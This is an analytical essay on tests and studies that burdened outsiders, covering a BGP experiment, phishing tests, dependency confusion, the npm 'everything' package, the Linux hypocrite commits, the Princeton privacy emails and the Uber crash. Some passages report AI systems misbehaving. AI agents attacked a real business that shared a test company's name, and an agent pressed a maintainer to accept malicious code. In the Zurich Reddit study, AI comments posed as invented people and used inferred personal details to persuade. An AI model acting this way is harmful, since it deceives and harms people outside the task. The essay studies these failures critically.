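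The researchers mentioned the 2010 accident in their notice and had taken more precautions. Their attribute was 32 bytes long, compared with 3,000 in 2010. They had tested it in a laboratory on two versions each of Cisco's IOS, Quagga and BIRD, another free routing program, and some of their collaborators had already run an equivalent experiment without complaints. They planned to make each announcement for only 15 minutes, published the schedule, gave an email address and promised to stop at once if anything went wrong. Snijders forwarded the notice to a European mailing list (*BGP Experiment*, 2018), and the news also reached Latin American operators.

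The first announcement went out on 7 January 2019. Cunha (2019) told the NANOG list the next day that routers running FRRouting (FRR) had reset their sessions, and that the researchers had halted the experiment when they heard about it. FRR is a free routing program that, according to Sophos, began in 2017 as an offshoot of Quagga. Quagga had passed the researchers' tests, but they had not tested FRR.

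The researchers had given their attribute the number 255, which the standard reserves for development. FRR contained development code that used the same number and misread the attribute. An FRR developer explained, in a message that Cunha answered on FRR's mailing list, that only copies built with one option were vulnerable.

One NANOG member asked why the researchers hadn't tested FRR first, since anyone can download it free. Cunha replied that they had now added it to their tests. Kletnieks (2019) said that nobody had a complete list of BGP software to test against, and that he had never heard of FRR. Snijders added that researchers would have to try every version and configuration, and that this was the developers' job. The details of the bug support him, because the researchers could have tested a copy of FRR without that option and missed the bug. Hilliard (2019) thought it a good result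 that the researchers had uncovered broken code and the developers had fixed it.

The researchers originally planned to resume on 16 January. Randy Bush, a network researcher on the list, objected that users would not install the fix within a week. The researchers postponed the next announcement to 23 January and told FRR users that this gave them two weeks to upgrade. They sent reminders to both lists the day before the announcement.

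About three hours after that announcement began, Ben Cooper, head of the network company PacketGG, complained to the NANOG list. He wrote that the experiment had again made large numbers of routes unstable and had affected operators in Asia and Australia who didn't know why. His company had blocked the researchers' network. Within 20 minutes, Cunha cancelled the experiment permanently.

It is unclear how much harm the second announcement did, because nobody on the list published measurements comparable to RIPE NCC's. Cooper gave no figures, although several people asked for them. Another member of the list said his monitoring service had seen only a few minor interruptions. But Cunha told FRR users he had cancelled the experiment because of "new incident reports", so Cooper may not have been the only person to complain.

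Many operators wanted the experiment to continue. They argued that the announcements were valid, that attackers now knew about the bug, and that only a failure would persuade some operators to upgrade. Bush replied that it isn't acceptable for researchers to exploit a bug just because attackers would. He noted that big providers test new software for six months or more before they install it, and that many small ones run cheap equipment on thin margins. Two weeks was probably too short for either group to upgrade.

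This makes the announcement of 23 January harder to defend than the first. On 7 January, the researchers had good reason to expect no trouble, but by 23 January they knew that any FRR router that was still vulnerable would drop its connection when it received their message. Another member of the list, who supported the experiment, suggested waiting a couple of months between attempts.

Advance notice did little to prevent either failure. Nobody knew about the bug before the first, so FRR users had no reason to act. They could have installed the fix before the second, but only if they had heard about it. Kletnieks observed on the NANOG list that the people who read such lists are mostly not the ones who run outdated software. Owen DeLong, also on the list, still relied on mailing lists to reach operators with outdated software. He proposed at least seven days' notice on as many lists as possible,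 a telephone number that someone would answer during the test, and a first route announcement of 15 minutes, with longer ones only after researchers had dealt with any problems.

Advance notice can also help an operator find the cause of a fault, but its value here is hard to judge, because in 2010 RIPE NCC and Cisco identified the faulty routers on the same day without it. The notice did at least give operators a chance to opt out. The researchers had named the address block and the time, so an operator who read the message could have asked its provider to filter the announcement beforehand.

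## Tests that used names belonging to someone else

A test can also affect outsiders through a name collision, which occurs when a name meant to be fictional or private also belongs to something real. In 2026, for example, AI agents attacked a real business because it shared a name with the fictional company they were supposed to hack.

The public naming systems that matter most here are package registries and the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Neither can distinguish a test from an ordinary request. A test therefore involves other people if it uses a name that they hold or that their software looks up.

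### Names and addresses reserved for testing

Eastlake and Panitz (1999) addressed this problem for domain names in *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*. They warned against inventing an unused ending, the equivalent of .com, for an organisation's own tests. If that ending later came into public use, the organisation's computers might still find the test version instead of the real one. They also warned that test software "can escape" and run against the live naming system, and that an example from a manual can end up in a finished product.

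Their document, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, reserves these names:

| Reserved name | Intended use |
|---|---|
| .test | Testing software that handles domain names |
| .example | Examples and documentation |
| .invalid | Names that are obviously not real |
| .localhost | A computer's connection to itself |
| example.com, example.net, example.org | Examples |

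To find a website, a computer first queries the root servers to learn who runs the ending of its name. Nobody runs .test, so the search stops there. Example.com exists, but nobody can buy it. According to Ars Technica's *Why has Microsoft been routing example.com traffic to a company in Japan?* (2026), the name leads to addresses assigned to the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which manages the internet's central lists of names and numbers. This keeps testers' traffic from reaching other people.

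A 2010 standard, RFC 5737, similarly reserves three blocks of 256 numerical addresses for documentation and advises network operators to filter them out. If someone copies a command from a manual and forgets to change the address, the traffic should not reach a stranger.

These protections fail if software bypasses the public system. *Microsoft mishandling example.com* reports that when its author set up a dummy account, email@example.com, in Microsoft's Outlook, the program chose mail servers belonging to Sumitomo Electric, a Japanese manufacturer. The public records for example.com correctly showed that it accepted no mail, but Microsoft's setup service had a wrong entry in its own database. The entry dated from February 2020, so Outlook may have been sending test passwords to Sumitomo for almost six years. TechRadar's *Microsoft has finally fixed a bizarre issue that saw it reroute traffic*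 reports that Microsoft fixed the error in January 2026, after researchers had noticed it.

Testers often have a practical reason to avoid reserved names. In a phishing test, the tester sends a deceptive email to see who gives away a password. A link ending in .invalid would reveal the deception. The tester also usually needs a working website to record who responds, and a public website can't use a .test name. People who test AI agents have a similar reason, because an agent that saw a reserved name might identify the test and behave differently.

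A tester can instead buy an unused domain and invent an organisation to go with it. But people are more likely to trust an organisation they already know, so testers may be tempted to borrow a real name.

### The Army's fake retirement-plan email

In February 2014, a US Army commander tested his staff with a phishing email that used the name of the Thrift Savings Plan (TSP), the retirement savings plan for federal employees and military personnel. Defense One's *Out-of-control Army phishing test results in new guidelines* (2014) reports that he sent the email to fewer than 100 people. It told them their accounts had been compromised and they should reset their passwords. The link led to tspgov.us instead of the plan's real address, tsp.gov.

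Many recipients forwarded the email to warn colleagues, and it eventually reached thousands of people at several agencies, including the Defense Department, the FBI and the Labor Department. Worried employees flooded the TSP's call centre, according to SC Media's *No employees fell for failed Army phishing test*. They had reason to worry, because a real breach in 2011 had exposed the identities of 123,000 of the plan's savers.

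Nextgov's *It Took Feds 13 Days to Unravel a TSP Cyber Hoax* (2014) used the TSP's internal emails to reconstruct the search for the sender:

| Date in February 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The phishing email goes out |
| 14 | Savers start contacting the TSP |
| 19 | The TSP traces the fake website to Huntsville, Alabama, where the Army has a base |
| 20 | The TSP links the website's address to an Army command in Arizona and contacts the Army; the exercise ends |
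| 24 | An Army official confirms the exercise, and the TSP posts a public warning about lookalike addresses |

The Washington Post's *Army pleased its fake phishing got no bites* (2014) says the search took nearly three weeks. Nextgov's figure of 13 days is probably more accurate because it comes from dated emails. Nextgov also writes that the Pentagon spent all 13 days trying to confirm who was responsible, but in its timeline the TSP contacted the Army only on the ninth day, and the Army took four more days to confirm.

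The TSP's security chief, John Ramsey, found that the fake website's registration details had entries such as "MyStreet" and "MyOrg" instead of a real address and organisation. So, unlike people who noticed the ZMap scans, the TSP had nobody to call. The Army unit also hadn't told headquarters about the exercise, and a separate organisation had set up the website. A Defense Department official blamed the delay on a bureaucracy spread over thousands of locations.

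Reports disagree about whether the commander had authorisation. The Washington Post wrote that he had acted on his own authority, but the Army official who replied to the TSP said that an agreement between a military task force and Cyber Command covered the exercise. Even if the official was right, the military could authorise a test only of its own staff. Only the TSP could permit the use of its name, and nobody had asked it.

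SC Media called the test something of a success because nobody fell for the email. But the recipients warned one another, so the commander couldn't tell how many would have spotted the trick on their own. Those warnings may have protected the staff, but they also spread the email, which burdened the TSP.

The TSP told the Pentagon that it was "very dismayed", according to a Washington Post report summarised in i360Gov's *Don't phish in our pond, TSP tells Pentagon*. Ramsey recommended telling all agencies not to use the plan's name in exercises. The TSP was also buying software to search the web for misuse of its name. The Pentagon began writing clearer guidance on phishing tests.

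The Justice Department also used this lure. ABA Journal's *Justice Department Hoaxes Employees in Security Test* describes an email signed by a supposed TSP account coordinator. The email alarmed employees who thought they had given their details to a criminal, and a security specialist in Oregon sent an urgent mass warning.

### Public packages with private names

Software developers build programs partly from ready-made packages, which a tool called a package manager downloads. Some packages come from public registries. Companies often keep others on their own networks because those packages contain confidential code, according to a ZDNet article quoted in *Dependency Confusion* (Schneier, 2021).

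A program's code lists the packages it needs, known as its dependencies, but doesn't always specify where to get them. If a stranger publishes a package with the same name as a company's private one, the company's package manager may download and run the stranger's version. This attack, which the security researcher Alex Birsan called dependency confusion, doesn't require tricking an employee the way phishing does.

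SecurityWeek's *Software Dependencies Exposed Microsoft, Apple to High-Impact Attacks* describes how Birsan tested the idea. In the second half of 2020, he found hundreds of package names that companies used but nobody had claimed on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. He published his own packages under those names and did the same on registries for two other languages. More than 35 organisations were vulnerable, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and Netflix. Microsoft paid him $40,000 for the discovery, and Apple, PayPal and Shopify paid $30,000 each.

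Each of Birsan's packages recorded the username, the computer's name and the folder where it was installed. He also received the organisation's public internet address. He said this was enough to identify the organisation and help its security team find the affected computer, without collecting too much sensitive information.

Birsan said that every organisation he targeted had given permission for security tests, either in a private agreement or through a public bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. This is much firmer authorisation than the Army had for using the TSP's name. But the companies could agree only to tests of their own systems. Birsan couldn't stop an unrelated company from downloading one of his packages if that company used the same name for a private package of its own. Outsiders may also install a new package to inspect it, as security vendors did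 with the one that an AI model published on PyPI in 2026.

The companies' permission also did not cover the registries. Dustin Ingram, a director of the Python Software Foundation, spent an hour removing some of Birsan's packages from PyPI. He said that such research burdens the volunteers who maintain the registry, and that there were better ways to protect all its users, not just companies with bug bounty programmes.

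The burden grew after Birsan published his findings in February 2021. Imitators appeared within 48 hours. Less than a month later, they had uploaded more than 5,000 packages to npm and PyPI, according to The Daily Swig's *Open source software repositories play 'whack-a-mole' as 'dependency confusion' supply chain attacks*. On 1 March, PyPI removed 3,653 packages linked to a single user after the software project CuPy complained that someone had taken the name of a package it was about to release. Two days later, the security company Sonatype found another 1,500 from the same user on npm.

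That user claimed to be warning people about the risks. Many of the other npm packages were labelled as being for security research only, but a Sonatype researcher found that many of these gave their publisher remote control of the computer they were installed on. Other packages on the registries stole passwords. The registries therefore couldn't rely on a package's label to tell whether it was safe. Sonatype's *PyPI Flooded With 1,275 Dependency Confusion Packages* describes a batch uploaded after the first rush, which collected much the same information as Birsan's and was probably also an attempt to find vulnerable organisations.

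Birsan didn't control his imitators, and criminals might have discovered the weakness without him. But Microsoft considered the weakness a design flaw that companies could fix only by changing how they installed software. A company that first heard of it from his article had very little time to make that change before the copies appeared.

### The package that listed every other package

An npm package called "everything" listed about 2.5 million other packages as its dependencies, which stopped their authors from withdrawing them. It didn't copy anyone's package name.

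An author may want to withdraw a package because it is obsolete or contains something private, but doing so can break other people's software. In March 2016, the withdrawal of a tiny package called left-pad disrupted many projects. npm apologised and tightened its rules. Willison (2024) explains in *npm install everything, and the complete and utter chaos that follows* that an author could no longer withdraw a package if another one on the registry depended on it.

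In late December 2023, a group of mostly students tried to publish a package that would install every package on npm. Willison calls this an experiment to see whether they would all fit on one machine. One contributor, Evan Boehs, said "We just thought it would be funny", so it was at least partly a prank.

Another contributor's account, *The package that broke npm (accidentally)*, describes how the group worked around npm's limits. No package could have more than 800 dependencies, so they divided the full list among 3,246 smaller packages and linked these to the main package through five more, for a total of 3,252. After they had published 454 packages in 32 minutes, npm temporarily blocked further uploads. They finished in batches late the next day. Each limit gave them a reason to ask npm whether it would accept such a large project, but they contacted npm only after other authors complained.

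The group had made its packages depend on every version of each package they listed, so npm's software blocked authors from withdrawing any of those versions. The group couldn't remove its own packages either, because they depended on one another in a circle, so it effectively had no way to stop the experiment.

They asked GitHub, which runs npm, for help during the holiday season, but nobody replied until 2 January. GitHub began removing the packages the next day, roughly four days after the group had finished publishing them. The group had added a notice asking people not to install "everything", and SC Media (2024) reports only 224 downloads by 3 January. But the notice couldn't prevent this kind of harm, which came from npm's record of dependencies and would have occurred even with no downloads.

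Authors could instead mark an npm package as deprecated, which warns users and removes it from search results. But the contents remain available, so this is little help to someone who has published a password by accident. Boehs pointed out that an attacker could have exploited the same rule to keep sensitive information online, and argued that it was better for the group to expose the problem first.

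PatrickJS, who had created the original version of "everything" ten years earlier, blamed a gap in npm's rules. Another developer, Matt Lucock, accused the group of "reckless negligence" and said the rules existed to protect the registry. Lucock had a good case, because similar packages had caused trouble before. In 2012, a package called "hoarders" depended on all 20,000 packages then on npm, and in 2023 npm removed another, called "no-one-left-behind".

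But npm had known about the problem for even longer than the group had. *On dependency squatter packages* (2016) announced that npm was removing several packages of this kind because they broke its terms of use. It assured authors that such packages could not stop them from withdrawing their own. Almost eight years later, npm's software still allowed one to do so. GitHub eventually found that "everything" had also broken its rules, but by then the package had affected every author on the registry.

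### Keeping test names away from the public

Public systems can't reliably detect that a name is part of a test. A domain lookup doesn't include the reason for the request, and a package manager downloads a research package in the same way as any other. Adding a label wouldn't solve the problem, since attackers could use it too. The test therefore affects whoever holds the name, as with the TSP and the npm authors, or whoever downloads what the tester has published under it.

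Testers can use realistic names more safely if requests for those names never reach public systems. An isolated environment can have its own domain name server and package registry, so a fictional company inside it can have almost any name. But if the isolation fails, that name may lead to a real company.

Testers can reduce this risk by registering the names themselves before a test. For a package, this means publishing a harmless placeholder. Davidsyckle (2022), a user of Python's discussion forum, considered doing this to protect his company's private package names. He acknowledged that it wasn't ideal for other PyPI users, who share the same set of names.

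An agent may also search for the fictional company and find a real one with a similar name, even if the testers own the domain. Testers should look for such businesses when they choose the name, and again before each new round of tests in case one has appeared since.

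## Studies that used strangers without asking them

Unlike many of the testers described so far, the researchers in three university studies between 2020 and 2025 deliberately contacted outsiders. They sent flawed code to Linux developers, legal questions to website owners and AI-written comments to members of a debating forum, without telling these people about the research. They had considered the possible harm but misjudged how much time, money and trust other people would lose. The AI agent that pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code in 2026 acted similarly to the Linux researchers, but nobody had planned for it to do so.

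### Flawed patches for Linux

The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, runs on billions of devices. Anyone can propose a change to it by emailing a patch, a piece of revised code, to the developers who maintain the relevant part. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota asked whether a malicious contributor could hide a security flaw in a patch that seemed to fix a minor bug.

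As a test, the researchers sent flawed patches to kernel maintainers. If a maintainer approved one, the researchers would immediately point out the flaw and supply a correct patch, so that the flawed one never entered the kernel. They kept each patch under five lines to save the maintainers time.

Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021) later traced five patches sent under two false names. They wrote their *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* for the Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux.

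| Date in August 2020 | Name on the patch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | James Bond | Maintainer ignored it, because developers had by then recognised the name as false |
| 9 | James Bond | Maintainers rejected it within hours |
| 20 | George Acosta | Maintainer accepted it |
| 20 | George Acosta | Reviewer found the mistake and suggested corrections; the sender never followed them up |
| 21 | James Bond | Maintainer found the mistake; the sender apologised |

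The researchers said the first patch was a genuine fix, sent under a false name because they had already set up the computer for the study. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) therefore excludes it and counts four study patches, though the paper mentions only three.

The accepted patch was supposed to contain a flaw, but the researchers had misunderstood the code they were changing, and the patch was harmless. They learned this when they asked about it after the maintainer had accepted it. Their paper still presented the patch as flawed and claimed that none of the flawed patches had become part of the kernel's code, although this one had. The researchers' mistake, rather than their safeguard, kept users out of danger.

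Maintainers caught every patch that really was flawed. In *Trust and the Linux kernel*, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2025), a senior kernel developer, complains that the paper ignored this, but he also admits, "We got lucky".

### The ethics ruling and the researchers' defence

American universities have institutional review boards, which review research on people. Wu and Lu did not consult theirs before sending the patches, because they did not think they were doing research on people. They consulted it only after Lu posted a summary of the paper on Twitter in November 2020 and readers objected. The board ruled that the study was not human research and gave them a formal letter of exemption.

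On 1 December, four security specialists asked a leading security conference, run by the engineering association IEEE, to reconsider its decision to accept the paper. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two co-signatories argued that the developers were human subjects and warned that the study could damage relations between academics and open-source developers.

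Wu and Lu (2020) defended their study in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, saying they had studied a review process rather than individuals, collected no personal data and put no users at risk. Their patches also led to fixes for three real but minor bugs. But they apologised for wasting the maintainers' time, and said they could not think of a better way to do the study. They also said they had learned not to decide for themselves whether a study involves human subjects.

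They said they had told the Linux community that malicious contributors could introduce bugs, and had shared their findings with it before submitting the paper. But according to the four critics, members of the kernel's core team had apparently never heard of the work. Telling some developers evidently didn't inform the whole community, much as the routing researchers' notices hadn't reached the operators who most needed them.

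### How a few lines of code led to 435 reviews

On 6 April 2021, another member of the research group sent the kernel developers five patches from a different project. The patches were poor, and Kroah-Hartman took them for a new round of the experiment. He replied, according to Sophos, "Please stop submitting known-invalid patches." On 20 April he asked maintainers to reject everything from the university until they knew what was going on. The next day, he proposed removing patches the university had already contributed and asked other developers to check them.

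He was wrong about the new patches. The advisory board said on 22 April that they appeared to be in good faith, according to a report by the Linux news site LWN quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. But the suspicion was understandable, because Wu and Lu had left identifying details out of their paper to protect the maintainers, who therefore couldn't tell which patches had been part of the study. Any of the hundreds from the university, or any from an unknown newcomer, might have been deliberately bad.

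The developers re-reviewed 435 contributions linked to the university, some of them years old. Mason and colleagues thank about 85 people for helping. The developers found that 349 contributions were correct and 39 needed to be removed or fixed. Other developers had already fixed another 25. Most of the rest no longer mattered or predated the research group. Only one of the 435, the harmless patch, came from the deceptive study.

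The researchers had tried to limit the demand on maintainers' time by sending very short patches, but the re-review took far longer than reading a few lines of code. When the patches first arrived, one maintainer had also tried to teach the supposed beginner how to correct the mistake. Mason and colleagues write that a university's willingness to waste this effort was especially hurtful.

Kroah-Hartman's reaction created some of the later work. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader accused him of unilaterally imposing extra work on maintainers, while another thought any project should remove suspicious code at once. On 29 April, a week after the board accepted that the new patches were probably in good faith, he was still posting removals under a notice that described the university's contributions as made in "bad faith". Cook (2021), who posted the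 board's report, agreed that this wording should have distinguished deliberate flaws from honest mistakes. Even so, the developers couldn't have ruled out deliberate flaws without checking.

On 23 April, the Linux Foundation asked the university to identify all the deliberately flawed code, withdraw the paper, and ensure that future experiments on people had ethics approval and, normally, the subjects' consent. The researchers apologised in an open letter the next day. Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* quotes them as saying they now understood that it was hurtful to make the community a research subject and waste its effort without its permission.

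The researchers withdrew the paper on 26 April. Kroah-Hartman says IEEE was hours away from revoking it and later stated that the paper had violated its ethical guidelines. The university promised ethics training for its staff. In January 2022, developers complained about another set of incorrect patches, and Kroah-Hartman says the university admitted the next month that the training had never taken place. That April, the university brought in a kernel developer to help.

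### Privacy questions from invented people

In December 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands were studying how websites applied two privacy laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Both let people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. The researchers emailed websites to find out how they would handle such a request.

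The researchers wrote as invented members of the public. According to Domain Name Wire, the supposed senders were people who might make a request in future and wanted to know how. MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that the emails mentioned neither Princeton nor a study. The lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, compared the method to secret shopping, in which researchers pose as customers.

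A Princeton privacy study emailed websites questions about the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The recipients included bloggers and non-profit organisations. The emails asked for a reply within 45 days, and their wording made some recipients fear an investigation or a lawsuit, as MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* describes. A secret shopper takes up a few minutes of an employee's paid time, but the owner of a small website may have no employees, and a question about the CCPA is hard to answer without knowing whether the law applies to the site.

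Jeff Kosseff, who taught cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy, publicised the complaints. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) quotes a privacy lawyer, apparently Kosseff, who would have needed to do research to answer the questions even after more than ten years of practice. He expected many businesses to pay outside lawyers just to avoid hearing from California's attorney general. It is unclear how many did, but owners had no way of knowing that they could safely ignore the email.

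The Princeton researchers could have foreseen that a legal question would alarm people. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), another research team told the owners of 4,754 websites about a real data-protection mistake on their sites, and randomly varied the message. After a letter from a legal research group that presented the mistake as a matter of legal compliance, 76.3% of owners fixed it, compared with 33.9% after an email from computer scientists that presented it as a privacy issue. The two messages also differed in sender and medium, so the legal wording can't explain the whole difference. But the experiment shows that owners take a legal approach seriously. That was useful there because the owners had something to fix, whereas the Princeton researchers knew of no such problem for most of the people they emailed.

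The researchers had also used an automated system to find the right email address for each website. Princeton University acknowledged that some emails might have gone to the wrong website or address, so even a careful owner might have had to work out why they had received the question.

The study ended within days of Kosseff's posts on 17 December. In a note dated 18 December on Princeton University's page about the study, Mayer apologised and said he was dismayed that people had taken the emails for security risks or legal threats. By 21 December, the team had promised to stop sending the emails, to write to recipients once more advising them to disregard the earlier message, and to delete the data. This was probably the best remedy available, but it didn't compensate anyone who had paid a lawyer, and it meant that the owners' answers would go unused.

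### AI-written comments in a debating forum

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI could do this. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that AI wrote more than a thousand comments.

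The AI models invented life stories to support their arguments. In various comments, they posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers also gave the models personal details about the person they were trying to persuade. According to Notebookcheck, these were gender, age, location, ethnicity and political views, which the researchers had inferred from the person's earlier posts.

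The researchers also falsely told the models that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to an instruction quoted by iAfrica. They apparently expected the models to be more cautious if told the truth. The researchers included this false information on purpose, whereas the false information in the prompts for the 2026 Irregular tests was a mistake.

According to a draft of the findings, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people said their view had changed. Some of this effect may have come from the invented experiences and personal details, so the result is weak evidence of how persuasive an honest AI would be. The researchers also noted that nobody had suggested that the comments came from AI. That may be evidence of how easily AI can blend in, but it also means nobody had a chance to object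 or leave.

The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated posts. In March, the researchers told the moderators what they had done and argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to block publication, discipline the researchers and apologise publicly, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. The moderators then told the forum's users about the experiment.

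Reddit threatened legal action. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university said it was investigating and that the results would not be published. As with the Princeton emails, withdrawing the results did not let users undo their part in the study. Some had discussed personal matters with someone who did not exist, and others could reasonably wonder whether they had too.

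### What the ethics boards did not ask

A university review board usually starts by asking whether a study is research on people. If it isn't, the board has little reason to ask anything else. The University of Minnesota's *Research Involving Human Participants* makes the university's board responsible for reviewing the research it covers. Once the board had decided that the Linux study was not research on people, no member had to estimate how much time the maintainers would lose or how they would react if they found out.

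Princeton's board had similarly treated the privacy study as falling outside human subjects research. This makes some sense if the aim is to learn about an organisation's practices. But such a study can still cost people money even if it collects no information about them, because a person has to read the email, and at a small website that person may also be the one who pays the lawyer.

In the LWN discussion, one reader doubted that the Linux study was an experiment on people in any serious sense. If it was, the reader argued, shops wouldn't be allowed to vary their prices to see the effect on sales. René Mayrhofer, one of the four critics of the study, answered that any harm, including wasted time, counts if people haven't consented to it, and that price experiments are ethically doubtful too. The reader still thought that treating a little wasted time as a serious breach trivialized the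 rules against medical experiments on unwilling people.

A board can ask about small harms without treating them as grave ones. The reader was right that a bad patch isn't comparable to an unwanted drug, but small harms add up. In an invented example, researchers email 1,000 website owners. If 950 each spend ten minutes on the question and the other 50 each pay a lawyer $500, the total is about 158 hours of work and $25,000 in fees. A board that asks only about personal data would overlook these burdens. The Menlo Report, American guidance from 2012 on the ethics of computing research, had already stressed informed consent.

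The Zurich case was different because the university's ethics commission had approved a version of the study. The moderators said that this version used arguments based on people's values and that the researchers later switched to personalised ones without approval. If so, a broader definition of human research would not have been enough, and the commission would also have needed to hear about the change before the researchers posted the new comments.

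### Would asking have spoiled the results?

Vumetric's *University of Minnesota researchers fail to understand consent* (2021) raises the question of how researchers can seek consent when doing so might change the findings. A maintainer who expects a flawed patch will probably read more carefully, and people who know that a comment comes from AI may judge it differently. The Zurich researchers called the lack of experiments in real settings "an unacceptable gap".

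Mayrhofer accepted that researchers may occasionally go without consent if asking would defeat a study of overriding public interest, but only under close supervision by an independent committee. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), describes taking part in a study as a service and says participants must know the risks, even when they are low. Neither the Linux nor the Zurich researchers tried the alternatives that would have kept at least part of the surprise.

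One alternative is to ask a project's leaders for permission. Readers on LWN compared the Linux study with companies' phishing tests, which a senior manager has normally approved and employees have usually accepted in their terms. A few leading kernel developers could have agreed to the study, kept a list of the false patches and blocked them from the code, all without the reviewing maintainers knowing. Above all, the list would have made the re-review unnecessary, because the leaders would have known that the patches of April 2021 weren't on it.

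A community's leaders can't consent for all its members. The Linux kernel's leaders decide what goes into it, but many maintainers are volunteers who have signed no employment terms. The moderators of r/changemyview could have permitted AI comments on the forum, but not the use of a member's inferred ethnicity or politics to persuade that member. Small websites have no common leader to ask. Leaders' consent therefore helps keep a test under control, but it is a poor substitute for the agreement of the people the test deceives.

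Researchers could instead ask people to volunteer for a test without telling them when it will happen. A maintainer might agree to receive a few false patches over the next year. Volunteers may be more careful than other maintainers, at least at first, so the test would probably make the review process look better than it is. But the kernel project now requires something like this. Kroah-Hartman summarises its rules as allowing research on public data but requiring developers to opt in to active research on their behaviour.

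Researchers can also answer part of the question from existing records. Wu and Lu had already collected 138 past vulnerabilities that small patches had introduced by accident, and used other historical records to estimate how often reviewers caught one common type of flaw. Their live experiment added very little, because it included only three patches that were really flawed. Maintainers caught all three, but, as with the three old devices in the Livermore scanning study, three results are too few to rule out a high failure rate. The experiment was too small to show that reviewers were easy to fool, or to support the advisory board's claim that the review process had worked as intended.

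The re-review was more informative, showing that maintainers had accepted mistakes in roughly 15% of the university's 435 contributions. At an earlier stage, LWN counted 42 bad patches out of 190 and suggested that this might be more interesting than the result the researchers were looking for. One group's patches aren't typical of the whole kernel, and honest mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than deliberate ones. But anyone could have studied these patches without deceiving maintainers.

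The Reddit moderators made a similar point about persuasion. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they noted that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. A downloaded discussion can't show whether an AI comment would have changed the original poster's mind. Researchers could study that with paid volunteers who know that some of the comments they read will be written by AI, but not which ones.

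The alternative for the privacy study was to say who was asking, as one email did on 14 December 2021, three days before the criticism began. In it, researchers from Princeton University (2021) introduced themselves, explained that they were studying how websites applied the GDPR and the CCPA, and asked for answers to a few questions. Website owners might give a university a more polished answer than they would give a customer, and some would not reply at all. But owners are supposed to tell people how they handle data requests, so the researchers needed surprise much less than someone testing whether a reviewer notices a hidden flaw.

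## The self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers is the only death among the cases described here.

Uber was testing unfinished self-driving software, which generally relies on machine learning, on streets where anyone might walk. Arizona allowed the tests and the operator had agreed to the job, but nobody had asked the other people on the road for their consent.

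The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents to find their causes. The NTSB does not assign blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Uber's software did all the driving on routes the company had mapped beforehand. The test relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, so she had to watch the road and keep her hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake.

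The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Its recorded data show how the software interpreted what the sensors detected:

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
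| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering is no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
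| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time for the car to stop. She was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and full braking could stop the car from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The software needed an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever it changed the object's label. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Herzberg was walking across the road, and the software never predicted that she would keep going.

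The software also never labelled her as a pedestrian. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because Uber hadn't programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only if the label stayed the same. Uber had foreseen this hazard but relied on its operators to handle it. Their training prepared them for people who crossed this way, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered such people routinely.

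### The one-second delay

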